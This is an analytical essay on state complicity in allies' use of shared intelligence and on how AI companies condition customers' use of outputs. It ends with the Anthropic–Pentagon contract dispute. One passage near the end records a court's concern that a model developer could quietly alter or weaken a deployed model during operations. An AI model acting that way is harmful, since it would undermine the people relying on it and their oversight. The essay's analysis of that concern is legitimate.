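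In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats suspected of smuggling drugs and killing the people on board. Sources said Britain soon stopped sharing intelligence about such boats because officials thought the strikes were illegal and feared that the United States would use British information to choose targets. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false but did not explain why. Courthouse News' *UK faces questions on complicity in US boat strikes* reported that the British government would not comment.

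The intelligence was much the same before and after September, and about as useful for finding boats, but the recipient began striking the boats it found. This is misuse of the intelligence rather than an error in it, because the strikes would be just as unlawful if every boat had been full of cocaine, and more accurate reports would only have made the crews more likely to die.

*The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, a Just Security essay that Milanovic co-wrote, applies Article 16 to the strikes. Intelligence about a boat's position can plainly contribute to an attack on it, and the ban on arbitrary killing binds both Britain and the United States. Whether the strikes are wrongful depends on which law applies. The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and the crews are combatants. The essay argues that drug trafficking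 is not armed violence and that the cartels the administration has targeted do not appear to have organised armed forces. Human rights law would then apply, and it allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat. The Coast Guard's record of arrests is strong evidence that other means were available.

Britain could not avoid responsibility by relying on the American legal opinion, because Article 16 concerns knowledge of the facts that make an act wrongful. A state that helps while knowing those facts is still responsible if it gets the law wrong.

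The legal element in question was knowledge. Before the first strike, British officials had good reason to expect arrests. By the time of the essay, the United States had carried out 20 strikes, killed 83 people and announced that it would continue. The essay concludes that no state sharing intelligence about boats or traffickers in the region could plead ignorance. That conclusion goes slightly too far when applied to any single report. If the Coast Guard was still intercepting some vessels, officials might have been sure that strikes would continue without being practically certain that a given report would lead to one. A rule based on risk would cover such cases, and the essay suggests that human rights law may contain one, though it acknowledges that this is unsettled.

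Milanovic is also one of the two experts Courthouse News interviewed, so the legal opinions on the case are less independent than they look. The other, UN human rights specialist Ben Saul, agreed that sharing usable intelligence would breach international law because its use in the strikes was foreseeable.

Other countries responded differently. Colombia said it would share nothing with US intelligence agencies until the strikes ended. Canada kept working with the Coast Guard but told the United States not to use Canadian information for the strikes. According to the essay, even formal assurances probably wouldn't protect a supplier much, since the supplier would still know how the information could be used.

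The strikes have continued. In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in August an attack on a boat in the eastern Pacific killed two people, according to The Irish Times' *US military kills two people in attack on boat in Pacific* (2026). Because the British government never confirmed the pause, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is still in place.

Britain's involvement may also have gone beyond intelligence. Ministry of Defence records show that British personnel served on US Navy ships in the Caribbean during the strikes (Overton, 2026, *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*). Their presence does not prove they contributed to an attack. But some lawyers at Nottingham had worried about a similar arrangement, in which a state sends staff to a joint operations centre. They feared that if the staff were "integral" to an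 unlawful operation, the state could become a joint perpetrator rather than just a helper.

### Ramstein and the duty to protect

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the state had a duty to protect people at risk from an ally's drone strikes. The case involved two Yemeni men who had lost relatives in an American strike in 2012. They argued that Germany had to act because the United States relays data between drones and their pilots through its air base at Ramstein, in western Germany. An appeal court partly agreed in 2019 and ordered the government to check whether the strikes were lawful, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2020.

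The Constitutional Court rejected the men's complaint on July 15, 2025, but held that the German constitution can oblige the state to protect the lives of foreigners abroad from another state's actions. This duty arises only if the danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the international law that protects life. The Court did not decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection, because it saw no serious danger of systematic violations. In making that assessment, it gave the government considerable room to judge whether the American legal position was tenable.

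This duty is wider than Article 16 because the affected people can invoke it before anyone has proved a particular wrongful act, and because it does not require intent or certainty on Germany's part. But a single unlawful strike, which could be enough for complicity under Article 16, would not trigger it. The judgment also leaves much to the government's own assessment, and a government has an interest in finding its ally's legal position tenable.

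### When the intelligence is wrong

Complicity is a poor basis for holding a state responsible when the intelligence it supplied was false. If an ally bombs a house because the supplier wrongly reported that it was a weapons store, the ally may have made an honest mistake and broken no rule. In that case, there is no wrongful act for the supplier to be complicit in.

*The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (Lubin, 2022) proposes a duty of care to fill this gap. In November 2019 an Israeli strike in Gaza killed a family of eight in a compound that the military had once listed as an "infrastructure target". Nobody had reviewed whether the site still served its old purpose or checked it for civilians. Israeli officials called it an innocent mistake. Lubin would instead compare the agency's work with what a reasonable intelligence agency would have done, looking at how well it verified, debated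 and documented its conclusions. If the agency had been negligent, the state would owe the victims compensation. An agency would not be liable for failures caused only by a limited budget or a lack of sources.

Existing law requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians. Lubin thinks this gives intelligence agencies almost no guidance on how to do their work. A duty of care would make a party that could have prevented an error liable for it. The Gaza case is the easiest kind to judge, though, because the same state produced the intelligence and dropped the bomb. If an ally had supplied the outdated listing, a court would also have to decide how much checking each state should have done, and the recipient might not be allowed to see the original sources.

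Lubin expects new technology to make errors more likely. Lubin borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for algorithms used in secret operations, because outsiders can't see the operation and the people running it may not fully understand the algorithm. That makes it harder to show that an agency was careless, but it also gives a careful agency more reason to test a system and record its limits before anyone relies on the results.

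A state may be found complicit in what an ally does with an AI system even if it doesn't know how the system works, because it may still know what the ally does with it. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, applies Article 16 to American aid for Israel's military, which has used AI to select targets in Gaza. Zigane argues that US officials have learned of unlawful attacks from reports by the United Nations and others. Zigane also infers an intent to facilitate the violations from the policy of supporting Israel's operations. This inference is weaker, because a state may support a war without wanting the crimes in it. Milanovic would reach a similar result by arguing that a state can't separate the violations from the war effort it meant to support if it is practically certain that its aid will contribute to them.

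### From states to companies

Article 16 does not apply to a company that sells an AI assessment. The closest international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not legally binding. They classify companies by their connection to a harm and set lower expectations for those with a more distant connection.

A company that causes a harm should stop and help put it right. A company that contributes to someone else's harm should end its own contribution, use whatever influence it has to reduce the rest, and help repair the damage. A company may be "directly linked" to a harm through its products or a business partner without having contributed to it. It should then try to influence the partner and consider ending the relationship, but the Principles do not expect it to provide a remedy itself.

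The payment company causes the harm when it suspends 495 innocent customers. If the provider misled the company about how often the flags are right, the provider contributed to that harm. The provider would also contribute to harm if it sold the flag to the security service. The UN human rights office's guide to the Principles gives almost the same example, in which a company hands over data on internet users to a government that uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. If the tax office leaked the list to the service against the provider's terms, the provider would probably be linked to the arrests without having contributed to them.

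Unlike Article 16, this scheme does not require proof of what the company knew or wanted before the company has to act. Knowledge can still move a company from one category to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank could come to be contributing to a client's human rights abuse if it knows about the abuse and, over time, takes no reasonable steps to prevent it. A provider that learnt of the tax office's leak and kept sending the office new flags would be in much the same position.

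## How do intelligence services attach conditions to what they share?

An intelligence service is seldom sure what an ally will do with a report, so it tries to settle the terms before sharing it. Most of its methods began as customs between agencies. Legislatures and courts added rules after some of those customs failed badly.

### The tools

Originator control lets the agency that produced a document decide who else may see it. An American agency marks the document "ORCON", and readers then need its permission to forward the document or copy parts of it into another one. This works well inside a single government, where every reader has a security clearance and answers to the same law. An official who ignores the marking can lose the clearance and the job, and may face prosecution. But the control can also keep information from people who need it. The commission that investigated the attacks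 of September 11, 2001 criticised this culture of secrecy, and in 2009 President Obama reversed the default, so that one American agency may now pass classified information to another unless the originator has marked it as needing consent.

Under the third-party rule, a country that receives intelligence agrees not to pass it to anyone else without the supplier's express permission. Richards (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Remote Warfare*, points out that the rule relies on trust and that a supplier can't always tell where its intelligence has ended up. No international court enforces the rule, so a supplier that discovers a breach can only complain or share less.

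That threat can make a recipient change its own law. Binyam Mohamed, a former British resident, said he was mistreated in Pakistan and Morocco after his arrest in 2002. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal published seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told Britain about his treatment. The British government had objected that publication would damage intelligence sharing, and the White House said it was deeply disappointed. In 2013 Parliament took away the courts' power to order this kind of disclosure of sensitive material.

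A written caveat may, for example, forbid the recipient to use a report in court or as grounds for an arrest. Canada used one when it told the United States not to use Canadian information for the boat strikes. The recipient's staff have to apply the caveat, so it fails if the person who acts on the report never sees it. The supplier has the same remedies as under the third-party rule.

Assurances between intelligence partners often concern the treatment of prisoners. Governments enforce them through diplomatic protest, often without a document to cite. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, usually avoids formal agreements with its partners. According to Richards, it wants to keep recorded details to a minimum and thinks that constant demands for paperwork imply distrust. A former British ambassador to Uzbekistan gave another explanation, that a lack of records can hide abuse.

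Services can also leave out what they don't want to expose. Some American reports have a "tear line", below which a shorter version omits the sources and methods so that more people can read it. The recipient cannot misuse details it never received, but it may need them to judge whether the report is true. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, German intelligence passed on reports from an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball and refused to let American interrogators question him. He had invented his story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the US secretary of state repeated to the United Nations.

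The last resort is to stop sharing. In May 2017, British police stopped giving American agencies information about the Manchester Arena bombing after details leaked to the press. They resumed within about a day, once they received new assurances. The United States reportedly slowed its intelligence sharing with Israel after Israel used American intelligence to destroy an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

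A supplier also loses something when it stops sharing, especially if it depends on the recipient. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found 128 cases after 2001 in which foreign services told British officers about mistreatment, and 13 in which officers witnessed it. Some officers raised no objection, or only a half-hearted one, because they feared damaging the relationship with the Americans. This experience casts doubt on a claim that Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott record from the Nottingham workshop, where one participant said that allies would stop sharing if they actually knew that a recipient was breaking international law.

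### The Arar case

Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, was changing planes in New York in September 2002 when American officials detained him. They sent him to Syria through Jordan. Syrian interrogators beat him with a cable, and he spent most of the next year in a cell he compared to a grave.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had noticed Arar when he met a man it was investigating. To the RCMP he was a "person of interest", someone who might be worth a closer look. But when it asked American officials to put Arar and his wife on a border watch list, it described them as Islamic extremists with suspected links to al-Qaeda. In April 2002 the investigators gave American agencies their entire case database on CDs. They attached no caveats, although RCMP policy required them. Some of the documents came from other Canadian agencies, which had attached their own caveats and had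 not agreed to the transfer.

In 2006 Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported that he had found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security. He thought it very likely that American officials had relied on the RCMP's information when they sent Arar to Syria, but found no evidence that Canadian officials had taken part in that decision. The RCMP investigators had believed that the usual rules on caveats no longer applied after September 11. In 2007 Canada apologised to Arar and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars.

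Arar's case combines error and misuse. The description of him was false, but sending him to be tortured would have been wrong even if the description had been true. A caveat could not have corrected the error, but it would have obliged American officials to ask the RCMP before using the material to deport him, and the RCMP could then have refused or corrected its mistake. Nobody knows whether the officials would have complied, since the United States did not take part in the inquiry. O'Connor recommended that the police attach caveats and check information for accuracy before sharing it, and that they never share it where there is a credible risk of contributing to torture.

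### Britain's Principles

The UK Government's rules are in *The Principles relating to the detention and interviewing of detainees overseas* (2019). They bind the three intelligence agencies, the armed forces and Ministry of Defence, the National Crime Agency and London's counter-terrorism police. The procedure depends on how likely officials think sharing is to lead to serious mistreatment.

| What officials conclude | What follows | Who decides |
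|---|---|---|
| They know or believe that unlawful killing, torture or extraordinary rendition will result | They must not share, and should try to prevent the act if they can do so safely | Nobody can approve it; ministers must be told |
| There is a real risk of one of these, or of cruel treatment, other rendition or unacceptable detention | They may share if closer study shows no real risk, or if reliable caveats or assurances bring the risk below that level | Senior staff, with legal advisers if the question is whether the risk exists |
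| A real risk remains | For torture, unlawful killing and extraordinary rendition, the presumption is against sharing | Ministers |

Before relying on a promise, officials must consider how clear it is, who gave it and whether anyone can verify it. They also look at whether the body that gave it has kept earlier promises and whether it has mistreated people before. A promise may be spoken, but officials must then record the conversation and, where feasible, send the other side a formal note of it. In an urgent military operation, staff may act without approval and report afterwards, unless they know or believe that the most serious mistreatment will happen.

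The absolute ban has two gaps. The Principles list cruel treatment short of torture only in the "real risk" rows, so officials who are certain it will occur can still put the case to a minister. The Principles also apply only where there is some connection to detention. Some respondents to the consultation asked for rules covering any transfer with a real risk of unlawful killing, but the commissioner who drafted the text kept the detention requirement. The Principles may therefore not cover intelligence that helps an ally bomb a boat whose crew nobody plans to arrest.

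The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has checked compliance with the Principles since January 2020, as the commissioner's office (IPCO) announced in *Oversight of The Principles* (2019). IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) reports a high level of compliance. MI5, the domestic security service, had misapplied the Principles three times and the counter-terrorism police once, and IPCO judged all four cases minor. In another case, the Ministry of Defence had assessed the risk posed by the foreign body it was dealing with, but a different body was holding the prisoner. This mistake defeats the purpose of the assessment, and it is easy to make when information passes through several organisations.

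High compliance with the Principles does not guarantee good outcomes. An assessment made in good faith does not breach the Principles if it later proves wrong. Agencies must tell the commissioner when their conduct may have led to mistreatment, but IPCO's published findings are mainly about whether officials followed the procedure. IPCO's report for 2025, published in October 2026, found that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of USB sticks, hard drives and other devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). An agency in that position would struggle to assure a partner that it knows where every copy of a report is.

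The UN Human Rights Committee wants Britain to remove any ambiguity from the "presumption not to proceed", according to Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 27*. The government began planning a review of the Principles in 2024. In August 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the new version would ban cooperation outright where there is a real risk of torture. In September the minister replied only that the review was under way (Oppong-Asare, *Intelligence Services*, 2025).

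### Canada's Act

Canada put its rules into law with the Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act of 2019. Under the Act, the government issues directions to the heads of departments. The RCMP's *Annual reports to the Minister* explains that these directions prohibit officials from disclosing or requesting information if doing so would create a "substantial risk" that someone will be mistreated. They also restrict the use of information that probably came from mistreatment. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, says its duties are much the same as under a 2017 ministerial direction.

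Officials first decide whether there is a substantial risk of mistreatment, which usually means that mistreatment is more likely than not, although a lower probability can be enough if the harm would be severe. If there is such a risk, they may share information only if they can reduce the risk, for example through caveats or assurances. If they can't tell whether these measures would work, the head of the department decides. Unlike a British minister, the department head has no express power to accept a risk that remains substantial. As an exception, the head can allow the use of tainted information if this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

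Department heads report to their ministers every year, and the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews how departments apply the Act. Its review for 2020 found that no case had reached a department head that year. In its *Review of the Departmental Implementation of the Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment* (2024), which covers 2021, NSIRA criticised an RCMP assistant commissioner who had overruled an internal committee's advice against sharing, partly because of the value of a future relationship with the foreign body. The directions do not allow such a trade-off. A similar consideration had influenced the British officers who kept quiet about American abuses, so a legal duty evidently does not remove the temptation.

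### What courts require before a transfer

The European Court of Human Rights set conditions for sharing in two judgments on May 25, 2021. Both concerned bulk interception, in which a service collects communications in large quantities and searches them later. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the Court held that national law must state clearly when a service may send such material abroad. The sending state must ensure that the recipient can store it securely, limit onward disclosure and prevent abuse. Confidential material, such as a journalist's, needs stronger safeguards, and an independent body must oversee transfers. But the recipient's protections need not be as good as the sender's, and the sender need not obtain a new assurance for every transfer.

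In *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Swedish law did not require the country's signals intelligence agency to consider people's privacy before sending material to a foreign partner, or to check whether the partner offered even minimal protection. This was one of three defects that led the Court to find a violation of the right to private life.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had set a stricter standard on May 19, 2020, in a case about the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. It held that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from German surveillance. Before the BND shares personal data from such surveillance, it must satisfy itself that the recipient will respect human rights and basic data protection, and it must record that assessment. It may not share the data if there is reason to fear that the recipient will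 use them for political persecution or inhuman treatment. Under this rule, the BND plainly could not give a list of donors to an opposition movement to a security service that jails such donors.

The German court also dealt with the third-party rule's side effect on oversight. If an oversight body counts as a "third party", a service can refuse to show it foreign intelligence, so the rule protects the service from scrutiny as well as protecting its sources. The court required Germany to set up its oversight and its agreements with partners so that the rule could not block independent review. A new supervisory body, the Independent Control Council, began work in 2022.

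### Can anyone check what the recipient does?

Human rights organisations have long argued that assurances against torture are worthless, because governments that torture prisoners also lie about it. In December 2001 Sweden handed two men to Egypt after Egypt promised to treat them properly. Swedish diplomats first visited them about five weeks later, and both men said they had been tortured. In 2005 the UN Committee against Torture found in one of the two cases that Sweden had broken the ban on sending people to face torture, and noted that the assurances included no way to enforce them. In 2019 the Committee asked Britain to consider no longer relying on assurances where the risk of mistreatment is serious (Human Rights Tracker, *CAT concluding observations 2019, paragraph 37*).

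The best reply is that some assurances can be checked. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Jordan's promise not to mistreat the preacher Abu Qatada if Britain deported him, partly because the promise was detailed and an independent organisation would visit him in prison. The court still blocked the deportation, because his trial might have relied on evidence obtained by torturing others. But Abu Qatada was famous and would have been held in a known place, which made his treatment easier to check. Outside monitors can't check in the same way who has looked up a name in a foreign database, so this reply is much weaker for assurances about information.

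Oversight has a similar limit, since a national watchdog can inspect only its own country's services. In 2018 the oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland warned of an oversight gap when services can exchange data across borders but their overseers cannot. Overseers from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) meet every year. In London in October 2025 they "explored opportunities for cooperation and collaboration", according to *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*. This falls far short of jointly inspecting what happened to a particular report.

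Britain's commissioner can struggle to get documents even from his own government. In July 2024, the foreign secretary refused to show him documents cited in applications for secret operations overseas. A new foreign secretary released them in September, after the commissioner made a formal demand under legal powers that do not extend to foreign services.

Courts can examine a supplier's conduct afterwards, but this may take decades. The CIA used British intelligence to send the Libyan dissident Abdel Hakim Belhaj to Libya in 2004, and Britain apologised in 2018. Two other Libyans allege that British intelligence led to their torture, and the government was ordered to find a cache of documents from Tripoli for their case (Tahir, 2026, *UK ordered to find 'Tripoli cache' of documents in Libya torture lawsuit*). American forces captured Mustafa al-Hawsawi in 2003, and a British tribunal held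 a trial in his case in June 2025. The tribunal then set out the intelligence agencies' duties to avoid complicity in torture (REDRESS, *UK tribunal clarifies when British intelligence agencies are complicit in torture*).

Defenders of sharing also point out that a service that rejects an imperfect assurance may have to withhold a warning about a bomb. That is a good reason to pass on the warning, but a weaker one for passing on a suspect's address when a description of the plot might be enough to prevent the attack.

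### Few partners and many customers

Most of these tools work because the parties expect to deal with each other again. A recipient that cares only about its own interests will keep a condition if

*q* × *V* > *G*,

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the condition, *q* is the chance that the supplier finds out and *V* is what it would lose if the supplier stopped sharing. Suppose an ally would gain 10 from a breach, but there is a 20% chance of discovery and its future intelligence from the supplier is worth 200. Its expected loss is 40, so it keeps its word. Now suppose a customer of an AI company would also gain 10, but could switch to a rival at a cost of 5. Even if the company was certain to discover the breach, the customer would lose only 5. Better monitoring would not help unless the company could also impose some other penalty or get its rivals to refuse the customer too.

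The third-party rule, caveats and assurances between states all depend on this kind of relationship. Originator control relies less on goodwill, but it needs an authority that can punish everyone who holds the document. An AI provider has that authority over its employees, but it has at most a contract with its customers. A provider with thousands of customers also can't have senior staff study each one's record, as British agencies do for a foreign service, or answer a consent request every time someone wants to forward a score.

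A provider with thousands of small customers can easily stop supplying one of them because it loses little by closing a single account. British officers, by contrast, hesitated to confront the Americans because Britain depended on them. But the threat of closing an account is also weaker against a small customer, who may be able to open a new one under another name.

A provider could still use something like the British procedure for its few most dangerous recipients, such as security services, police forces and companies that resell assessments to them. It would need to decide in advance which risks rule out a sale, who can approve doubtful cases and what evidence would make a promise credible. For everyone else, the stripped version carries over best, because software can leave out the same details for every customer. The flag for undeclared political payments could go to the tax office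 with the account and the transactions to check, but without the name of the movement. Inspectors could then compare the payments with the declarations they hold. A leaked list would be less useful to the movement's home country, unless that country's security service already knew what the system was looking for.

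## What do AI companies require of those who use or pass on outputs?

An AI company usually sets the same conditions for all its customers. Most of these are in its usage policy, the published rules on what people may do with its models and their outputs. The company's commercial terms make the policy part of each customer's contract. Customers usually accept the terms by clicking a button, and in doing so they give an assurance much like those that intelligence services ask of each other.

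Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends requests to its models, including people who use Claude through another company's product. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Microsoft revised its code of conduct for business customers in April 2025, and its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a clarification of its terms on output content from November 15.

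| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of banned uses | Suggesting whom to arrest; tracking people without consent | Profiling people by their traits; police work without approval | Tracking or monitoring people without consent | Face recognition for US state or local police |
| High-risk decisions | Review by a qualified person, who can change the result; disclosure to the affected person | Human review | Human supervision | "Appropriate human oversight"; no passing off AI decisions as human ones |
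| The customer's own users | Policy applies to them too | Customer must not permit them to break the policies | Ban covers distributing content as well as generating it | Customer must build in controls against misuse |
| Penalties and checks | Warning, slower service, suspension or termination | Loss of access, with a right of appeal | Automated and human checks for misuse | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |

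### Banned uses

The four companies differ most over assessments of people. Anthropic forbids customers to "make or suggest decisions" about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release early. Because the ban includes suggestions, it applies even when a police officer makes the final decision. OpenAI allows police and intelligence work that it has reviewed and approved, but it forbids anyone to predict crimes solely from people's traits or profiles.

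Some of Microsoft's rules depend on who receives the output. Microsoft bans face recognition "by or for" a US state or local police department, so a contractor may not run the search and hand over the match. Customers also may not infer sensitive information about people without their explicit consent, except for lawful use by governments, police and courts under judicial oversight in a country with a fair and independent judiciary. Like the German court's conditions for the BND, this exception depends partly on the recipient's institutions, but here a software customer has to judge them.

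These bans have some odd results when applied to the flag for undeclared political payments. All four companies would prohibit the security service's use if the service described it honestly. Anthropic allows anti-money-laundering checks that account holders have agreed to, so the payment company might be able to use the flag. The tax office is the most careful of the three recipients, but it could have more trouble. If failing to declare a payment is a crime, choosing whom to investigate looks like a banned law-enforcement decision. AI companies ban uses by type because they can't easily observe how well a recipient checks the results.

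The companies can also grant exceptions. Google may do so where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, and OpenAI approves individual partners for particular uses. The published policies are therefore defaults, and outsiders usually can't tell which customers have different terms.

OpenAI's furthest-reaching rule on outputs bars customers from using them to train rival models or supplying them to someone else who will. OpenAI says the rule is for safety, because training on outputs can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's business. A company can thus set conditions on outputs that have left its service when it wants to, but OpenAI's policy contains nothing as detailed about passing on an assessment of a person.

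### High-risk decisions

Bans deal mainly with misuse. To guard against error, the companies rely on a human looking at an assessment before anyone acts on it.

Anthropic has the most detailed requirements. It lists eleven high-risk areas, including credit, insurance, housing, hiring and immigration status. A credit score counts as high-risk if someone uses it to decide on a loan. Someone with suitable training or experience must "meaningfully review" the output and have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI produced the output. Customers can skip the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals.

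Google and OpenAI leave more to the customer. Google requires supervision only when an automated decision has a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights. OpenAI requires human review of actions as well as decisions, and its list of sensitive areas includes "financial activities". That category would cover the payment company's suspensions, which don't fit clearly into any of Anthropic's eleven areas. Neither company adds a general duty to tell the affected person about the AI.

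One weakness of Anthropic's disclosure rule is that customers need not name Anthropic or Claude. A rejected rental applicant can be told that AI played a part without being told whose AI it was. The applicant then can't report a mistake to Anthropic, and Anthropic loses a way to learn about its model's mistakes.

Anthropic has extended these rules to more customers. In 2025 it said that they applied only to consumer-facing outputs, "not for business to business interactions". A firm that sold credit scores to a bank could have argued then that it had no duty to arrange a review. The current policy drops that limit and covers anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. It still excludes internal analysis that is not the final recommendation. A seller can't easily use this exclusion for credit scores, which the policy names, but a summary of a tenant's rental history is harder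 to classify.

### One assessment on its way down the chain

Suppose a software firm uses Claude to assess people who apply for small loans and sells the assessments to a lender. The lender later forwards one applicant's assessment to a landlord who is considering that person as a tenant.

The firm's program sends the applicant's records to Anthropic through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Anthropic can block the request or suspend the account if it detects a violation. But the required human review would happen later, so Anthropic cannot tell from the request whether the firm's clients review every assessment or none. Some business customers also arrange for the AI company to keep no record of their requests, which leaves less to examine afterwards.

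Once the firm has the assessment, the contract matters more than the software. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, the school owns the outputs and must judge whether they are suitable, and whether a human should review them, before using or sharing them. It must warn its own staff not to rely on factual claims without checking them, but it does not have to attach that warning when it sends an output to someone else.

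OpenAI's business terms put the same burden on the customer. The May 2025 version made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and barred them from using outputs, or permitting their users to use them, in ways that broke OpenAI's policies. This resembles a flow-down term, which obliges a customer to impose the same condition on the next party, but OpenAI's terms left customers to decide how to control their users.

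Companies set stricter terms for synthetic voices than for other outputs, and require customers to pass those terms on to their own users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers who create voices from text prompts to make their users disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Microsoft tells customers who offer personalised voices to bind their users to a list of conditions, including immediate loss of access for a breach. A false credit assessment can do as much damage as a cloned voice, but the danger is less obvious to the people who handle it because it looks like ordinary paperwork.

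If the lender gets the assessment by logging in to the software firm's application, it is one of the firm's users. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend a user who broke the rules, and could suspend the user itself if the customer did not. If the firm emails the assessment instead, the lender never accesses the AI service and has no account to suspend.

| Where the assessment is | What the AI company can see | What it can do |
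|---|---|---|
| In the API | The request and the answer | Block, warn or suspend |
| With the software firm | Only what the firm's later requests reveal | Ask how the firm uses the service; suspend the firm |
| With a lender who uses the firm's application | The requests that the lender's activity triggers, often without its name | Have the lender's account suspended |
| With a lender who received an email | Nothing | Put pressure on the software firm |
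| With the landlord | Nothing | Very little |

The landlord is making a housing decision, which Anthropic also treats as high-risk. A new review would be useful, since the assessment was for a small loan and may be a poor guide to whether someone will pay rent. But the landlord has not accepted any terms, and whether a licence could still bind them is a separate legal question.

Anthropic's terms for schools require customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. Its terms for other businesses contain a similar clause. Anthropic could use it to ask the software firm who its clients are and what it tells them, though the clause does not require Anthropic to ask.

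OpenAI's 2025 terms also required customers to indemnify it, which means covering its costs, if someone sued it over their applications or over use that broke the agreement. This gives the software firm a financial reason to supervise its clients, but the indemnity protects OpenAI and gives the rejected tenant no new right.

The companies have a good reason not to track every assessment to its final user. They would have to inspect the confidential files of lenders, hospitals and law firms that never chose to deal with them, which would create a privacy problem. A flow-down term avoids this because each party monitors only the next one, but it works only if someone in the chain is willing to enforce it.

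### Government customers

A government can often demand changes to a company's standard terms. On April 30, 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for American agencies. OpenAI still forbids uses that break its policies, but under this version it can no longer suspend an agency for breaking them. It can suspend an agency only when the law requires it or during a "Security Emergency", and it must keep supplying the service during a dispute. The version also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI.

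OpenAI therefore has less power over an agency than over a small business, although an agency can do more harm. One argument for this is that a benefits office shouldn't lose a system thousands of people depend on because a supplier interprets a policy differently. Agencies also answer to courts, inspectors and legislators. That protection is weaker for secret work, where those overseers may know little about how an agency uses AI.

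OpenAI has separate principles for national security work. It refuses to support a government's mass surveillance of its own population, or AI systems that trigger decisions about arrest, detention or essential services without human judgement. It doesn't rule out targeting, but systems that perform critical parts of it need "heightened scrutiny". Human judgement can mean setting the type of target, the area and the time limits in advance, rather than deciding on every strike. OpenAI also accepts that its view of sensitive operations may be limited, and wants public oversight bodies to do most of the checking.

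Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Its published policy bans targeting and "battlefield management", so military work of that kind depends on an exception the public can't read. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over what such an exception should contain.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Claude was already running on classified American networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions beyond the law.

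On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from military contracts. The Pentagon issued the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight them in two courts.

A federal court in California ruled in August that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

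The government's best argument is that elected officials, rather than software companies, should set the limits on surveillance and weapons. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove a company's management. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to work out during an operation what each tool could be used for.

The appeals court's majority also accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Unlike a rifle maker, who can't change how a rifle shoots after delivery, a company that trains a model can change what later versions refuse to do, and the customer may find it hard to detect a subtle change. A supplier that disapproves of a war might weaken the tool that soldiers rely on. The government had to show only that Anthropic could do this, not that it had.

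Anthropic replied that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely or alter it inside the military's systems during an operation. This is a strong answer to the fear of sabotage, but a company without access to the system also can't see or stop a forbidden use there. Anthropic's two limits would therefore have depended almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word.

The best argument for the limits themselves is based on what Anthropic knew about its product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. The limit on surveillance concerned misuse rather than error. American agencies can legally buy a great deal of personal data, and AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Amodei thought the law had not yet adapted to this capability.

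Anthropic could also say that it never tried to take a tool away from anyone. It asked for contract terms, and the Pentagon was free to reject them and buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day the talks collapsed. Refusing to buy would have settled the disagreement. The designation went further and served as a warning to other suppliers of what might happen if they asked for similar assurances.

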